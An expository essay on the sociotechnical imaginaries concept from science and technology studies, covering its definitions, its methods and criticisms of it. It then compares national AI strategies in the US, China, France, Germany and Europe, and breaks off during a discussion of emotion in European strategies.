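# Sociotechnical imaginaries as a way to anticipate AI futures, and the error of treating imagined futures as actual ones

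## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a group's shared vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. The group builds this vision into its institutions and performs it in public. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in a 2009 article on nuclear power, and researchers have since used it to study energy, medicine, cities and artificial intelligence.

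Governments, companies and campaigners act on visions of what AI will become, so it helps to know where those visions come from and why they last. People who have shared a vision for long enough can start to treat it as a fact about the future. Their critics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a quite likely outcome only because someone imagined it.

### The nuclear power comparison

Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. Both countries had long tied nuclear power to their vision of the nation, but in different ways. The US state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could get out of control and had to be contained. The South Korean state pursued "atoms for development", importing nuclear technology and making it part of its scientific and political practice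 to build up the country. President Park Chung Hee set out this link between science and growth in 1966 and 1967, and in 1972 he added an article to the constitution on promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy.

Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two visions lay behind very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island (Pennsylvania, 1979) and Chernobyl (1986), and to the anti-nuclear movement. If the state has promised containment, an accident makes people ask whether the containment is good enough, and American opponents of nuclear power took that question to court. The notes to *Containing the Atom* list four Supreme Court cases from 1978 and 1983, on issues including the cap on the industry's liability and the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island.

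A state that has promised development treats safety worries as something for the national programme to manage. When the safety of two planned reactors was widely debated in 1988, the South Korean science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to calm the public. In 1992 another ministry set up a foundation to ease concern about nuclear facilities. The government later offered $300 million, a yearly fee of $8.5 million and the headquarters of the nuclear power company to the region that would take the country's nuclear waste. South Korea also capped liability for nuclear accidents at 3 billion won in 1975 (about $6.2 million) and at 50 billion won in 2001, still far below the American total of $10 billion.

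South Korea did not become a democracy until the late 1980s, and its governments had kept the public out of science policy. Its response to an accident in 1979 may therefore owe as much to authoritarian rule as to a shared vision. Jasanoff and Kim do point to historians who stress spontaneous popular consent under Park, which would mean the vision was not only an official one. Comparing two countries cannot settle the matter. According to *Methodological Pointers*, from the Harvard STS Program, where Jasanoff works, this kind of comparison is not necessarily meant to find causal connections that hold across cases.

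In *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability*, Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues (2021) later compared the US with Germany, India and the UK, looking among other things at how each country settles nuclear disputes. Americans settle them in court, Germans through political mobilisation and legislation, and the British through Cabinet-level policy. They warn against reading the comparison as a set of fixed national positions, since several imaginaries coexist in any country.

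### Three definitions, from 2007 to 2015

The term is a little older than the article. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling proposed a study of the US, South Korea and Germany, to run from July 2007 to June 2009. They defined imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and of social order" centred on innovative scientific or technological projects.

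Jasanoff and colleagues open with the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean stem cell scientist who was found to have fabricated results. Even so, in one poll nearly 70 percent of South Koreans wanted to give him and his team a second chance if they really had the "indigenous technology" to produce cloned human embryos. Observers abroad attributed this to nationalism. Jasanoff and colleagues thought South Koreans had understood the scandal perfectly well and were judging it by what the technology could do for the nation's future. They expected each country to judge technology by its own idea of the national future, with its own fears: over-regulation and terrorism in the US, falling behind in South Korea, and lawless innovation in Germany.

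The idea has precedents in Benedict Anderson's description of nations as imagined communities and Charles Taylor's work on "social imaginaries", the common sense by which ordinary people understand how they fit together. Neither gave technology much of a role. The anthropologist George Marcus had written about "technoscientific imaginaries", but those belonged to scientists. Rudek (2021) recounts in *Capturing the invisible* that Jasanoff and Kim chose "sociotechnical" to cover many kinds of people and their ideas of the collective good.

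The 2009 article changed the definition to describe imaginaries as "collectively imagined" and the projects in which they appear as "nation-specific". The new definition suited a comparison of two states, but it excluded the visions of companies and protest movements.

The definition that most people now quote comes from *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a 2015 book edited by Jasanoff and Kim. It defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Shared understandings of social life and social order animate these visions, and people see that order as "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". The definition no longer mentions the nation, and Jasanoff wrote that other organised groups, such as corporations, social movements and professional societies, can hold imaginaries too. The Harvard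 STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* gives examples such as the Gates Foundation, IBM, Apple, Greenpeace, and the professions of medicine and law.

The book itself focuses on nations more than its broadened definition suggests. In a review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, Matthew Paskins pointed out that most chapters still follow national lines, and that other groups appear mainly where they encounter a national imaginary.

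Some later papers date the 2015 wording to 2009, and some writers mix the two definitions. An essay on Dutch flood defences from CASTAC (2024), a group of anthropologists of technology, combines the 2015 book's wording about visions of desirable futures with the phrase "design and fulfilment" from 2009. This small error matters for anyone studying an AI company, because the 2009 definition covers only nations.

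### What each part of the definition asks for

Suppose the government, schools and most parents in some country come to share a picture of the future in which every child learns with a personal AI tutor, so poor children get the same attention as rich ones.

A sociotechnical imaginary is collectively held. According to the Harvard STS Program, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only when others come to share it and people start working to make it real. Jasanoff restricts the term this way because otherwise every prediction would qualify. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, doubts that this distinction can be maintained. A vision spreads from person to person until the analyst declares that a community has adopted it, and it is unclear what "adopted" adds to "spread". He also objects that a group such as a political party contains factions that imagine rival futures, which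 the singular "imaginary" hides. Both objections seem right, and the sensible response is to say who holds the vision and who in the group does not.

A vision is *institutionally stabilised* when it becomes fixed in laws, budgets, organisations and habits. Park's constitutional article is a clear example. In the tutor country, stabilisation would mean a budget line, a procurement office and a new element in teacher training.

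A sociotechnical imaginary is *publicly performed*, meaning that people act the vision out where others can see. One chapter of the 2015 book deals with Rwanda under Paul Kagame, who wanted to rebuild the country on information technology. At the opening of a telecentre there, schoolchildren sang and put on a funny skit they had written about how computers would transform their lives.

*Desirable* means desirable to the people who hold the vision. Another chapter follows Cecil Rhodes, whose personal plans for mining, farming and the physical separation of people grew into a collective imaginary and then into the infrastructure of a racist state. Elsewhere in the book, Jasanoff's shorter definition adds "(or of resistance against the undesirable)". This matters for AI because it includes groups that work to prevent a future they don't want.

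The future society is imagined as *attainable through, and supportive of, science and technology*. The tutors are supposed to make society fairer, and that fairer society is supposed to keep paying for better tutors.

As the 2007 proposal already explained, calling a future "attainable" also means that an imaginary both describes a future people could reach and prescribes it as the one they ought to reach. "Every child will have an AI tutor" sounds like a prediction. When the education minister says it, it is also an instruction to civil servants and a promise to parents, but nobody notices that "will" has more than one meaning. Beck and colleagues find the same combination in expert accounts of a sustainable future, which look descriptive but carry a view of what is desirable. A listener who hears only the description will ask whether the future is going to happen and may never ask who decided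 that it should. But the prescription does not make the description false, since a future that someone is promoting may also be likely.

### Co-production

The definition builds on co-production, an older STS thesis that Jasanoff set out in 2004. According to this thesis, people make knowledge and technology together with social order, and each shapes the other. On this view, it is too simple to say that technology arrives and society adjusts to it, or that society decides what it wants and engineers deliver it.

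In the tutor country, engineers would need a measure of learning to build the tutor, and they would pick one that software can record. Schools that bought the tutor would start to judge pupils and teachers by that measure. Researchers would then have plenty of data on learning as the tutor measures it, and engineers would use their findings to design the next version. After ten years the country would have a new technology, a new science of learning and a new idea of what a teacher is for, and nobody could say which came first.

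Many such combinations are possible, and most never happen. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* uses the concept to help explain why some win support over others. Beck and colleagues add that a vision itself needs explaining, because it grew out of a society's own history and commitments, whereas other research on the future tends to treat it as an outside force that drives change.

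The weak point is the lack of a clear mechanism. Rudek observes that the 2015 definition does not explain how or why a particular imaginary becomes collective, or how anyone would measure the effect of performing it. If an imaginary is both a product and an instrument of co-production, almost any sequence of events is consistent with the thesis. The thesis is useful for guarding against accounts in which influence runs in only one direction, but it does not predict which vision will prevail.

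### Origin, embedding, resistance, extension

In the last chapter of the 2015 book, Jasanoff traced imaginaries through four phases. The first is *origin*, when an individual or a small elite group forms the vision. In *embedding*, people then tie it to tangible things, such as buildings, machines, laws and money, and to the society's existing values. In *resistance*, some people reject the vision or want a different one. In *extension*, the vision reaches new places, where people have to embed it again in local conditions.

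Extension can change a vision a good deal. *Shaping the future*, a 2025 review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, covers 306 papers that use the concept. One of those papers examined how three countries adopted what was supposedly a single model of innovation, that of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The UK confined it to a cluster at Cambridge and hoped to revive British leadership. Portugal spread it across a national network to catch up. Singapore, short of space, made it part of a strategy of global alliances.

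The phases are only a rough guide. A study of negative emissions technologies in Sweden, which remove carbon dioxide from the air, found a vision that technical experts and some policymakers had accepted but that spread no further because it meant little to the wider society. Evidence for whole life cycles is also limited. Fewer than ten of the 306 papers dealt with historical imaginaries, and most looked at material from the 2000s and 2010s, a short period for observing how a vision rises, meets opposition and spreads.

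### How an imaginary differs from its neighbours

Several other terms cover nearby ground, and the tutor country has an example of each.

A *policy agenda* is a government's list of planned actions, such as putting AI tutors in 500 schools by a set year with money from a named fund. The Harvard project describes imaginaries as less explicit than agendas, less tied to one issue or goal, and less politically accountable. Voters can punish a minister who misses the 500-school target, but it is much harder to hold anyone accountable for the vision of a fair, AI-taught society that made the target seem obviously desirable.

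A *problem frame* defines what is wrong. Tutors look like an answer if the trouble with the schools is a shortage of teachers, but like a distraction if the trouble is child poverty. A frame can contribute to an imaginary, but it is about one issue and need not describe a future.

A *master narrative* is a story about the past that gives the present its meaning, such as "This nation has always risen through its schools." An imaginary may draw on such a story, but it focuses more on the future than on historical memory.

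An *expectation* is a specific claim about what a technology will do, made to win money, attention or allies. For example, a company tells the ministry that its tutor will put pupils a year ahead in mathematics. Researchers in the sociology of expectations start from the premise that such claims have effects in the present, because they justify investments and bring partners into line whether or not they come true. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference between an expectation and an imaginary with Industry 4.0, the German programme for digital manufacturing. Individual firms promised better processes and new business models, while the imaginary was a picture of Germany's industrial future and its place in the world. Either can also fail without the other. If the mathematics results disappoint, the company may lose its contract while the ministry looks for a better tutor.

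A *vanguard vision* is a future promoted by a small leading group that the wider society has not yet adopted. Stephen Hilgartner introduced the term in 2015. In the tutor country, AI tutors would be a vanguard vision while a few researchers and founders talked about them at conferences and parents had never heard of them. Some vanguard visions become imaginaries, but many do not. The Swedish case shows that support from experts and officials is not enough, so a vision that seems to be everywhere in AI circles may still not become an imaginary.

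A *forecast* is a statement about a future event that is specific enough to be scored. It usually gives a probability and a date, such as a 70 percent chance that half of the country's state schools will use an AI tutor by the end of 2030. The forecaster need not want this to happen, and nobody has to share the forecast or act on it. In 2031, anyone can check whether it came true. An imaginary as a whole is too vague to score, although it usually contains claims that somebody could turn into forecasts by making them more specific.

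A *scenario* is a worked-out story of one possible future, offered with or without a probability. For example, a scenario might describe how, by 2035, the AI tutors work well and the village schools close because nobody needs them. Its writer need not want or expect this future. In practice, scenarios are harder to separate from imaginaries, because their writers have to choose what to hold fixed. Beck and colleagues make this criticism of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which selected pathways to fit temperature targets that governments had already agreed, and so produced a narrow set of technical routes to one endpoint. Similarly, if the ministry commissions four scenarios for 2035 and all four have an AI tutor in every classroom, the writers have built the shared vision into their assumptions, whether or not they meant to.

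## Planning a study: what counts, what to read and what to compare

Anyone who calls a vision a sociotechnical imaginary needs separate evidence that it meets each part of the definition. The country with the AI tutors can serve as an example again.

A ministry's strategy paper is evidence only of the ministry's own vision. To show that the wider country shares it, a researcher needs to find teachers, parents or opposition politicians who describe the same future and don't work for the people promoting it.

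A study needs to identify which institutions have adopted the imaginary. The best evidence of adoption is something that would be expensive or embarrassing to undo, such as a budget line that survives a change of government. A press release is weaker evidence because an institution can easily ignore it later.

The researcher should note where people perform the vision, which might be at a minister's visit to a demonstration classroom, a trade fair or a school open day. They should also note who attends and what part each group can take, because parents who only applaud have a different place in the vision from parents who can refuse.

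Strategy papers rarely spell out the social order that their vision treats as good. In their 2007 proposal, Jasanoff and colleagues broke the question of what that order is into smaller ones that a researcher can put to a text or an interviewee: which national needs the technology should meet, who belongs and who is responsible, which pasts the country wants to abandon, who is ahead of whom, and who wins and loses.

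Carrigan points out that the parts of the definition can vary independently. A vision may have a large budget and few believers, or millions of believers and no budget, and he asks whether such different cases are the same kind of thing. This is a fair question because the definition sets no minimum score. A study can deal with this by reporting the evidence on each part separately. Readers can then see, for example, that the tutor vision has firm institutional backing but doubtful public support, which the label "imaginary" alone would hide.

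Timing also matters. According to the Harvard STS Program, imaginaries are easiest to see while they are emerging, being fought over or becoming established in institutions. A study of the tutors would do better to start with the first parliamentary debate than with a year when the contracts are merely renewed.

### A company head's vision and a feared future

Suppose the head of an AI company publishes an essay about a society in which machines do most of the work and everybody lives on a share of the profits. On its own, the essay is evidence only of where an imaginary might begin, although the Harvard STS Program notes that people who lead institutions may be especially effective at creating imaginaries. A researcher would next examine the company.

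The researcher would check whether hiring, research spending and product plans follow the essay. Staff repeating its phrases would be weak evidence, since their boss pays them. Stronger evidence would be a sacrifice by the company, such as turning down a profitable contract that didn't fit the vision. Showing that the wider country shares the vision would take evidence from ministries, courts and schools. Without that evidence, it is at most a vanguard vision. Nobody has settled how many adopters are enough, so the researcher should write down a threshold before reading the material, to avoid fitting the threshold to it.

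Human extinction is a hard case for a different reason. Hardly anyone desires it, so it falls under Jasanoff's clause about resisting the undesirable. Jasanoff and Simmet (2021), in *Renewing the Future*, write of collective visions of "desired and undesired futures". The Harvard STS Program also mentions postwar imaginaries of nuclear and biological catastrophe.

To count as a sociotechnical imaginary, a feared future must still come with a picture of a good society. The researcher would study how a group imagines the world in which people have averted extinction, and two groups with the same fear can imagine that world very differently. One might want an international agency to license the largest AI systems. Another might want a few careful laboratories to build the most advanced systems first and share the results. Both imagine a good order that people reach partly through science. A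 group that wants to give up advanced computing permanently doesn't imagine such an order, so "sociotechnical imaginary" is probably the wrong term for its vision. The tests concern who holds a vision and how firmly, not how likely extinction is, so a well-founded fear can fail them.

### What to read, watch and attend

The Harvard STS Program lists six sources of evidence (documents, images, ethnography, controversies, fiction and comparison) and advises researchers to combine them.

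Most studies begin with documents such as hearings, court opinions, speeches, policy reports and press coverage, because they are easy to get. The analyst looks for recurring themes, such as "American exceptionalism", and for how a text assigns risk and responsibility. Documents are useful for studying what a state has committed itself to, and they may be almost the only source on the distant past. But official texts favour the imaginations of elites, so the Harvard guidance also recommends "gray literature", the material that campaign groups and movements publish themselves. A methods guide from the STEPS Centre, a British research centre on sustainability, adds meeting minutes, instruction manuals and blogs. It also advises researchers to look for what is absent. An omission deserves a closer look when the text would be expected to cover the subject, as when a strategy for AI tutors never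 mentions teachers.

Images matter most for studying companies and movements, many of which leave no official record. Films, websites and advertisements can reveal how powerful people picture the public, and what they prefer to leave out. Simmet spent eight months with a development organisation in Dakar, Senegal, that promoted solar power. As Jasanoff and Simmet describe it, the organisation's logo put a small person at the centre of a globe, and its pamphlets showed groups of people deliberating. But the diagrams for its solar-powered milk scheme listed equipment as an input and "$$$" among the outputs, and included people mainly as the technicians, accountants and managers who kept the scheme running. Images don't show how viewers interpreted them, so a study of advertisements needs interviews to support any claim about the audience.

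Ethnography means spending time with people, watching what they do and asking open-ended questions. It can uncover assumptions that nobody has written down. CASTAC's *Anthropology, STS, and the Politics of Imagination in Navigating Socio-Environmental Change* describes a meeting in a Ho Chi Minh City hotel in late 2010, where Dutch and Vietnamese planners began work on a plan for the Mekong Delta. The Dutch consultants drew two axes, one for climate change and one for economic growth, which gave four possible futures. They wanted to find policies that would make sense in any of the four. One Vietnamese delegate asked why there were four futures and not five. Others complained that the method gave no concrete steps towards a desirable outcome. The Vietnamese side then built the whole plan around a single future, "Agro-Business Industrialization", which many took to be the government's favourite.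 The Dutch participants thought their hosts had not understood the method.

Someone who read only the finished plan would find one vision of the delta and could easily miss the disagreement about what planning is for. But a researcher at a hotel meeting learns nothing about what the delta's farmers want, and every further site takes more time. The STEPS Centre warns that this kind of research is long and expensive, and that some groups are harder to access than others. Ethnography is worth doing when the question is how a vision works in practice, or when the documents agree so closely that they may be leaving out disagreement.

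Controversies force people to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated, and they bring in people who seldom write reports. One of the papers that Hendriks and colleagues reviewed is about the dispute in China over precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the patient's biology. State and industry saw it as vital to national competitiveness, while activists worried about democracy and social justice. Western debates about new medicine often centre on ethics and religion, so the dispute helps to show what is specifically at stake in the Chinese vision. But a study made up only of disputes may miss the strongest imaginaries, because those may be the ones nobody disputes.

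Fiction supplies images that people later use in politics. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* gave opponents of genetically modified crops the word "Frankenfoods". A popular novel or film is not by itself evidence of an imaginary, since people enjoy plenty of stories they neither believe nor act on. The researcher has to trace the link from the story to a protest, a speech or a law. Fiction is a good source when the people under study keep bringing it up.

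### Three countries and three technologies

People seldom write down or argue about an assumption they all share. To notice it, a researcher needs a second place where people assume something else, which is the main reason to compare places.

In 2007, Jasanoff and colleagues proposed a study of nine cases, covering nuclear power, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology, each in the United States, South Korea and Germany. They wanted one old technology, one current and one emerging. Some reviewers recommended studying only stem cells, but the team refused because it was looking for features that recur. A habit that appears only in a country's stem cell policy may have more to do with embryos than with the country, but if it also appears in policy on reactors and nanoparticles, it is probably national.

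The countries had to be similar enough to compare. All three were democracies with broadly free-market policies, heavy investment in technology and a record of public disputes about it. Before starting, the team wrote down some of the differences that it expected to find:

| | United States | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy style | Competing interest groups | State working with organised interests | Organised interests negotiating |
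| What experts do | Separate science from politics to produce objectivity | Lend authority to policy | Help to reason on everyone's behalf |
| How policy treats the public | As stakeholders | As part of the national interest | As people who reason |
| Hoped-for benefit | Staying ahead, winning | Catching up, developing | Renewal, regaining a lost position |

A South Korean official who expects citizens to support a national effort and an American official who expects them to defend their own stakes may both think they are simply describing "the public". Each description looks like a choice only when compared with the other. The proposal gives another example, that US policymakers generally did not question the benefits of innovation and tended not to assess them formally. Someone who read only American documents would have little reason to notice this, but it stands out in comparison with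 the European Union, where people were debating a "fourth hurdle", a requirement to show that a new technology was likely to benefit society.

The team planned to conduct about 50 interviews in each country and to study official documents, one or two leading newspapers and a few television programmes. It also planned to attend government demonstrations, protests and consensus conferences (events that inform citizens about a technology's risks and benefits). It would focus mostly on the previous five years, but it also marked turning points when a national vision might have changed, such as German reunification and the end of military rule in South Korea.

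A design like this has risks. Researchers who write down the expected differences first may find them too easily, although the team did promise to test and refine its expectations. Choosing three countries also encourages the assumption that imaginaries are national in scale. Jasanoff and Simmet now advise researchers to treat scale as something the people under study construct. If a company describes its product as a project for all humanity, the researcher should ask who gains from that description and whose way of life it leaves out.

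Nine cases are also a lot of work. The 2009 article covered one technology in two countries, and Rudek notes that Germany joined the published comparison only in 2013. Someone with a year to study the AI tutors could compare them with one older classroom technology, such as educational television, in two countries. Those four cases would be enough to begin separating what is specific to AI from what is specific to the country.

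### What researchers have studied so far

Hendriks and colleagues offer the broadest view of how people have used the concept. They started with 1,823 publications that cited the 2009 article or the 2015 book, listed in two databases up to 10 December 2021. They dropped theses, book chapters, conference papers and anything not in English. From the rest they picked 177 papers that named Jasanoff or sociotechnical imaginaries in the title, abstract or keywords, and another 435 that used related words such as "visions" or "expectations". After going through all 612, they kept 306 and rejected the others because they mentioned the concept only in passing or summarised it without adding anything.

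Two of the reviewers settled doubtful cases by discussion, so a different pair might have chosen a somewhat different set. Dropping book chapters also excluded the case studies in the 2015 book itself. The search ended almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so the review is a poor guide to how well the concept has worked for recent AI.

Energy was the most common topic, and papers on energy dealt most often with nuclear power. Many papers dealt with health, especially fertility treatment and other aspects of reproduction. Another group covered data, digitalisation and AI, often in schools or "smart cities". Climate change received surprisingly little attention, and few papers examined race, sexuality or gender. The 306 papers appeared in 150 journals, and 105 of those journals had published only one of the papers. Many authors were therefore probably writing for readers new to the concept.

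The shortage of historical studies (there are fewer than ten) matters because a researcher who looks only at the present may mistake an old vision for a new one. Tidwell and Smith (2015), in *Morals, Materials, and Technoscience*, traced the American idea of energy security and found evidence against the common practice of dating it to the 1970s. A study of AI that covered only the years since 2022 could make the same kind of mistake.

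Rudek looked more closely at the methods of 43 papers on energy. Eighteen used interviews, 13 content analysis, seven discourse analysis and six participant observation. For material, 22 papers drew on documents from governments and other major stakeholders and 13 on the media. Only five used documents from non-governmental organisations, and two used observations from fieldwork in communities. Popular culture was missing, apart from a paper on Nikola Tesla and utopian novels about electricity. Most worryingly, only seven of the 43 papers clearly showed how they had analysed their data, what each imaginary consisted of and how its parts were connected. Most of the others were closer to lists of imaginaries, with no explanation of where these came from, so readers cannot check them.

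### Common faults and how to spot them

Several critics ask who the "collective" is supposed to be. One is Carol Bacchi, who developed a method for examining how policies define the problems they are meant to solve. Jasanoff has linked imaginaries to national political cultures, but Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections*, objects that the concept of "political culture" has its own history. She traces it to the United States in the 1920s, when it appealed to people worried about strikes and riots because it gave an impression of national unity. A researcher who starts from a national political culture may therefore assume the agreement that the study ought to demonstrate.

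Svea Kiesewetter, Lina Rahm and Johanna Tangnäs reply, in the same post as Bacchi, that every phase of an imaginary involves tension. They suggest reading "collectively imagined" as "often represented as". This is sensible because documents can show how people represent a future much more easily than what a whole society believes. When Kiesewetter studied Swedish policy on digital education, she found several partly conflicting positions on the use of data in schools behind an apparent consensus. Jasanoff and Simmet argue that a study should find out how a collective forms rather than take it as given. That answers the objection in principle, but plenty of papers ignore the advice. They contain sentences such as "Germany imagines" or "society believes", without naming anyone who holds the view or mentioning anyone who disagrees.

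A second complaint is that researchers apply the label to almost any vision. Jasanoff and Simmet themselves warn that careless use is diluting the concept. They want researchers to explain how an imaginary took shape, and they object to energy researchers who treat it as a ready-made cause. For example, a paper might say that a country built few wind farms because it had a coal imaginary, then cite the lack of wind farms as evidence of that imaginary.

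Their defence is not entirely convincing. Bacchi quotes a 2013 article in which Jasanoff and Kim wrote that imaginaries "help shape social responses to innovation", which is a causal claim, though a mild one. Jasanoff and Simmet also say that interpretive concepts either illuminate something or fail to, and are hard to call strong or weak. This makes it hard to say what would count against the concept. Readers can at least test a paper by replacing "imaginary" with "idea" throughout. If nothing is lost, the author has probably given no evidence about institutions or public performance.

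The reliance on elite texts has drawn criticism too. Tidwell and Tidwell (2018), in *Energy ideals, visions, narratives, and rhetoric*, argue that most findings reflect the categories of experts and the state, and they propose studying citizens' values in daily life. Their own project, the Social Energy Atlas, uses methods from linguistics to study how people's stories about energy vary from place to place. Ethnographers in coal and uranium country in the American West found that miners imagined the future of energy differently from the consumers at the centre of the dominant vision. Researchers can also look beyond the state by choosing a wider range of documents. Longhurst and Chilvers (2019), in *Mapping diverse visions of energy transitions*, compared 12 visions from different institutional settings.

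Jasanoff and Simmet respond that the 2009 article was always concerned with how "everyday people" come to accept a national vision. But the original proposal described its interviews as "elite interviews", mostly with officials, expert advisers, leading scientists and activists, so the criticism has some merit. Elite texts are still the right material for some questions. A study of what a government will fund, for example, should use what its ministers write. Relying on elite texts becomes a problem when a paper is titled as a study of a nation's imaginary but its materials are a dozen government reports.

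Some findings are too abstract to be of much use. *Unboxing the imaginary*, a study of how people in high-tech development imagine the future, argues that the concept often relies on notions so broad that they hinder research on actual acts of imagining. Hendriks and colleagues found the same few results repeated under slightly different names, such as "techno-optimism", "technofixes" and "high modernism". They want researchers to explain why these visions last, since other papers have already shown that they exist. One remedy is to study a particular tool in a particular workplace. Winter (2025), in *Longing and Lacking*, did this by examining how expectations of "System X", a leading Swedish technology for crime prevention, played out in the daily work of municipalities. A finding is too abstract if it would fit any country and any technology, and the researcher could have written it before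 reading any documents.

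## Comparing national AI strategies

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for AI, usually with a list of measures and sometimes with funding. Many governments published their first one between 2017 and 2020. These strategies are easy to compare because they are public, dozens of countries have one, and they deal with the same technology at about the same time.

### Fourteen documents from four countries

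Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They picked China and the US because both claim to lead in AI, and France and Germany because they are the most powerful states in the EU and approach AI differently. They included documents that governments in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially published as AI strategies and that contained some policy measures. They made one exception, for a June 2021 document from the new Biden administration.

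The comparison covers 14 documents of very different kinds. The five American ones include a report on a White House summit with industry, an executive order and two Defense Department strategies. The three Chinese ones are a national development plan, a three-year action plan and a white paper on technical standards. The three French ones are an expert report, a speech by President Macron and a website. The three German ones are the national AI strategy, a broader high-tech strategy and the government's comments on an EU white paper.

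They first read all the documents closely, regardless of country, and noted themes in how the writers described AI's present and future. Then they grouped these themes into a few building blocks that appeared in all four countries. Last, they worked out how the blocks formed a story, and what kind of society the story led to in each country. They paid more attention to the structure of the argument than to the funding and rules the documents list.

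The paper supports its findings with quotations and gives no counts, so readers can check a passage but can't tell how typical it is. It also seems to rest on one person's reading, since Bareis says in his dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), that he carried out the whole analysis. Anyone repeating the study could ask a second person who hasn't seen the building blocks to code some of the documents.

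A bigger problem is that the comparison mixes different types of document. The American warning that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people" comes from a defence strategy, and no other country's set includes one. Macron referred to Descartes in a speech at the Collège de France, where such a reference is to be expected. Some of the contrast between countries may therefore reflect the differences between speeches, plans and military papers. A safer design would compare the German national strategy with the Chinese development plan first, then add the other documents and see whether the findings change.

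### The story all four governments tell

Governments present AI as a break with everything before it, as the next in a line of great achievements, or sometimes as both. The report on the 2018 summit quotes President Trump as saying that the United States was "on the verge of new technological revolutions". His technology adviser Michael Kratsios placed AI in a tradition that included American oil and American medicine. Both versions make AI seem to arrive by itself and obscure the people who decide to build it.

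After presenting AI as inevitable, the strategies turn to competition. If AI is coming anyway, a country can only be early or late, and the governments link being late to the decline of the whole society. The German high-tech strategy states that "the fast beat the slow", and Chinese planners called AI "a new focus of international competition". The strategies thus go from describing AI as inevitable to treating it as a national necessity.

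The last step in the argument is that AI might cure diseases or destroy jobs, and this uncertainty requires a leader. Macron told his audience "you can count on me" to build the renaissance that Europe needed. The Chinese plan told officials to work "with a spirit of hammering nails". Kratsios divided the task among industry, universities and government.

Bareis and Katzenbach find the last step inconsistent with the first, since it is hard to see what a leader could do about an unstoppable historical force. They think the inconsistency helps politicians by giving them both a reason for everyone to go along and a role for themselves. Yet a government can consistently believe that it cannot stop AI from spreading but can influence who benefits, much as a small country can prepare for rising seas it cannot stop.

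Bareis and Katzenbach borrow from the media scholar Vincent Mosco the idea that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". This lets them ask why people find a belief so compelling. They don't test whether the governments were right to expect disruption, so their findings can't count as evidence against that expectation.

### Four imagined societies

The story leads to a different imagined society in each country. The German government imagined AI mainly in manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and promised citizens participation, freedom of action and self-determination. Bareis and Katzenbach think these promises echo the German constitution, but find the goals vague.

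The French vision is humanist and gives the state a large role. In it, AI would detect illness early, help areas without doctors and make city transport emission-free. Macron also warned that technology could become a means of control, and described preventing this as a moral duty.

The American documents describe AI development as driven mainly by free markets. In this vision, the government's job is to remove barriers so that companies and workers can reach their potential, and the success of American technology is also the success of American society.

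The Chinese planners imagined AI throughout daily life, improving living standards and helping the country cope with an ageing population. They also wanted systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", so the authorities could act early and keep society stable.

Bareis and Katzenbach call these differences "probably not surprising", given how different the countries are. The story the strategies share is more informative. A useful way to check the differences is to look for sentences that could not have appeared in another country's strategy. Almost any government could have written the Chinese sentences about living standards, but the one about group psychology would look very odd in the German document.

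Guy Paltieli read several democratic governments' AI strategies as political texts and found that they treat citizens as being in control of their own data and also expect them to share it for the common good. This makes the contrast between a China that monitors people and democracies that set them free slightly less clear.

### What had changed by 2025 and 2026

Thirteen of the 14 documents date from 2017 to 2020, so the study is now a history of the first wave of strategies.

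American policy has changed direction twice since then. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in July his administration published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*. Much of the plan repeated themes from the 2018 summit, and Kratsios, who had spoken there about removing barriers to innovation, was one of the officials who introduced it. The newer parts include a strong emphasis on data centres, the electricity to run them, and exporting American AI to allies. In December 2025 Trump turned to domestic barriers, ordering the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court.

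In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses more on getting people and firms to use AI, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party included AI Plus in its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026. The policy's main fields include science, industry, consumption and public administration, so it retains the vision of AI as a tool of government.

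The European Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan still refers to an "AI race" in which the EU risks falling behind China and the United States.

### Fear, hope and pride in 22 European strategies

In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) examined how governments use emotion to win readers over. By "normative entrainment" they mean leading readers to feel and think in line with a view of what AI ought to be. They collected 28 strategies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and dropped those that covered only one sector. That left 22 documents from 21 countries, including two from Finland, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages.

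They first mapped the parts of each document, such as definitions, examples, threats and measures. While looking for passages that define good AI, they noticed how often a threat appeared next to an opportunity, so they began coding for emotions too. They then grouped the passages into six smaller narratives, and then into three large ones.

In the first narrative, AI is good when it serves people and treats them fairly, and bad when it displaces them or invades their privacy. This narrative appears mostly where a strategy defines AI, so a definition that looks technical often includes a view of how society should work.

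The second makes AI feel familiar and national. Czech officials reminded readers that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". The Finnish strategy mentions asking Siri for advice, and the Cypriot one compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.

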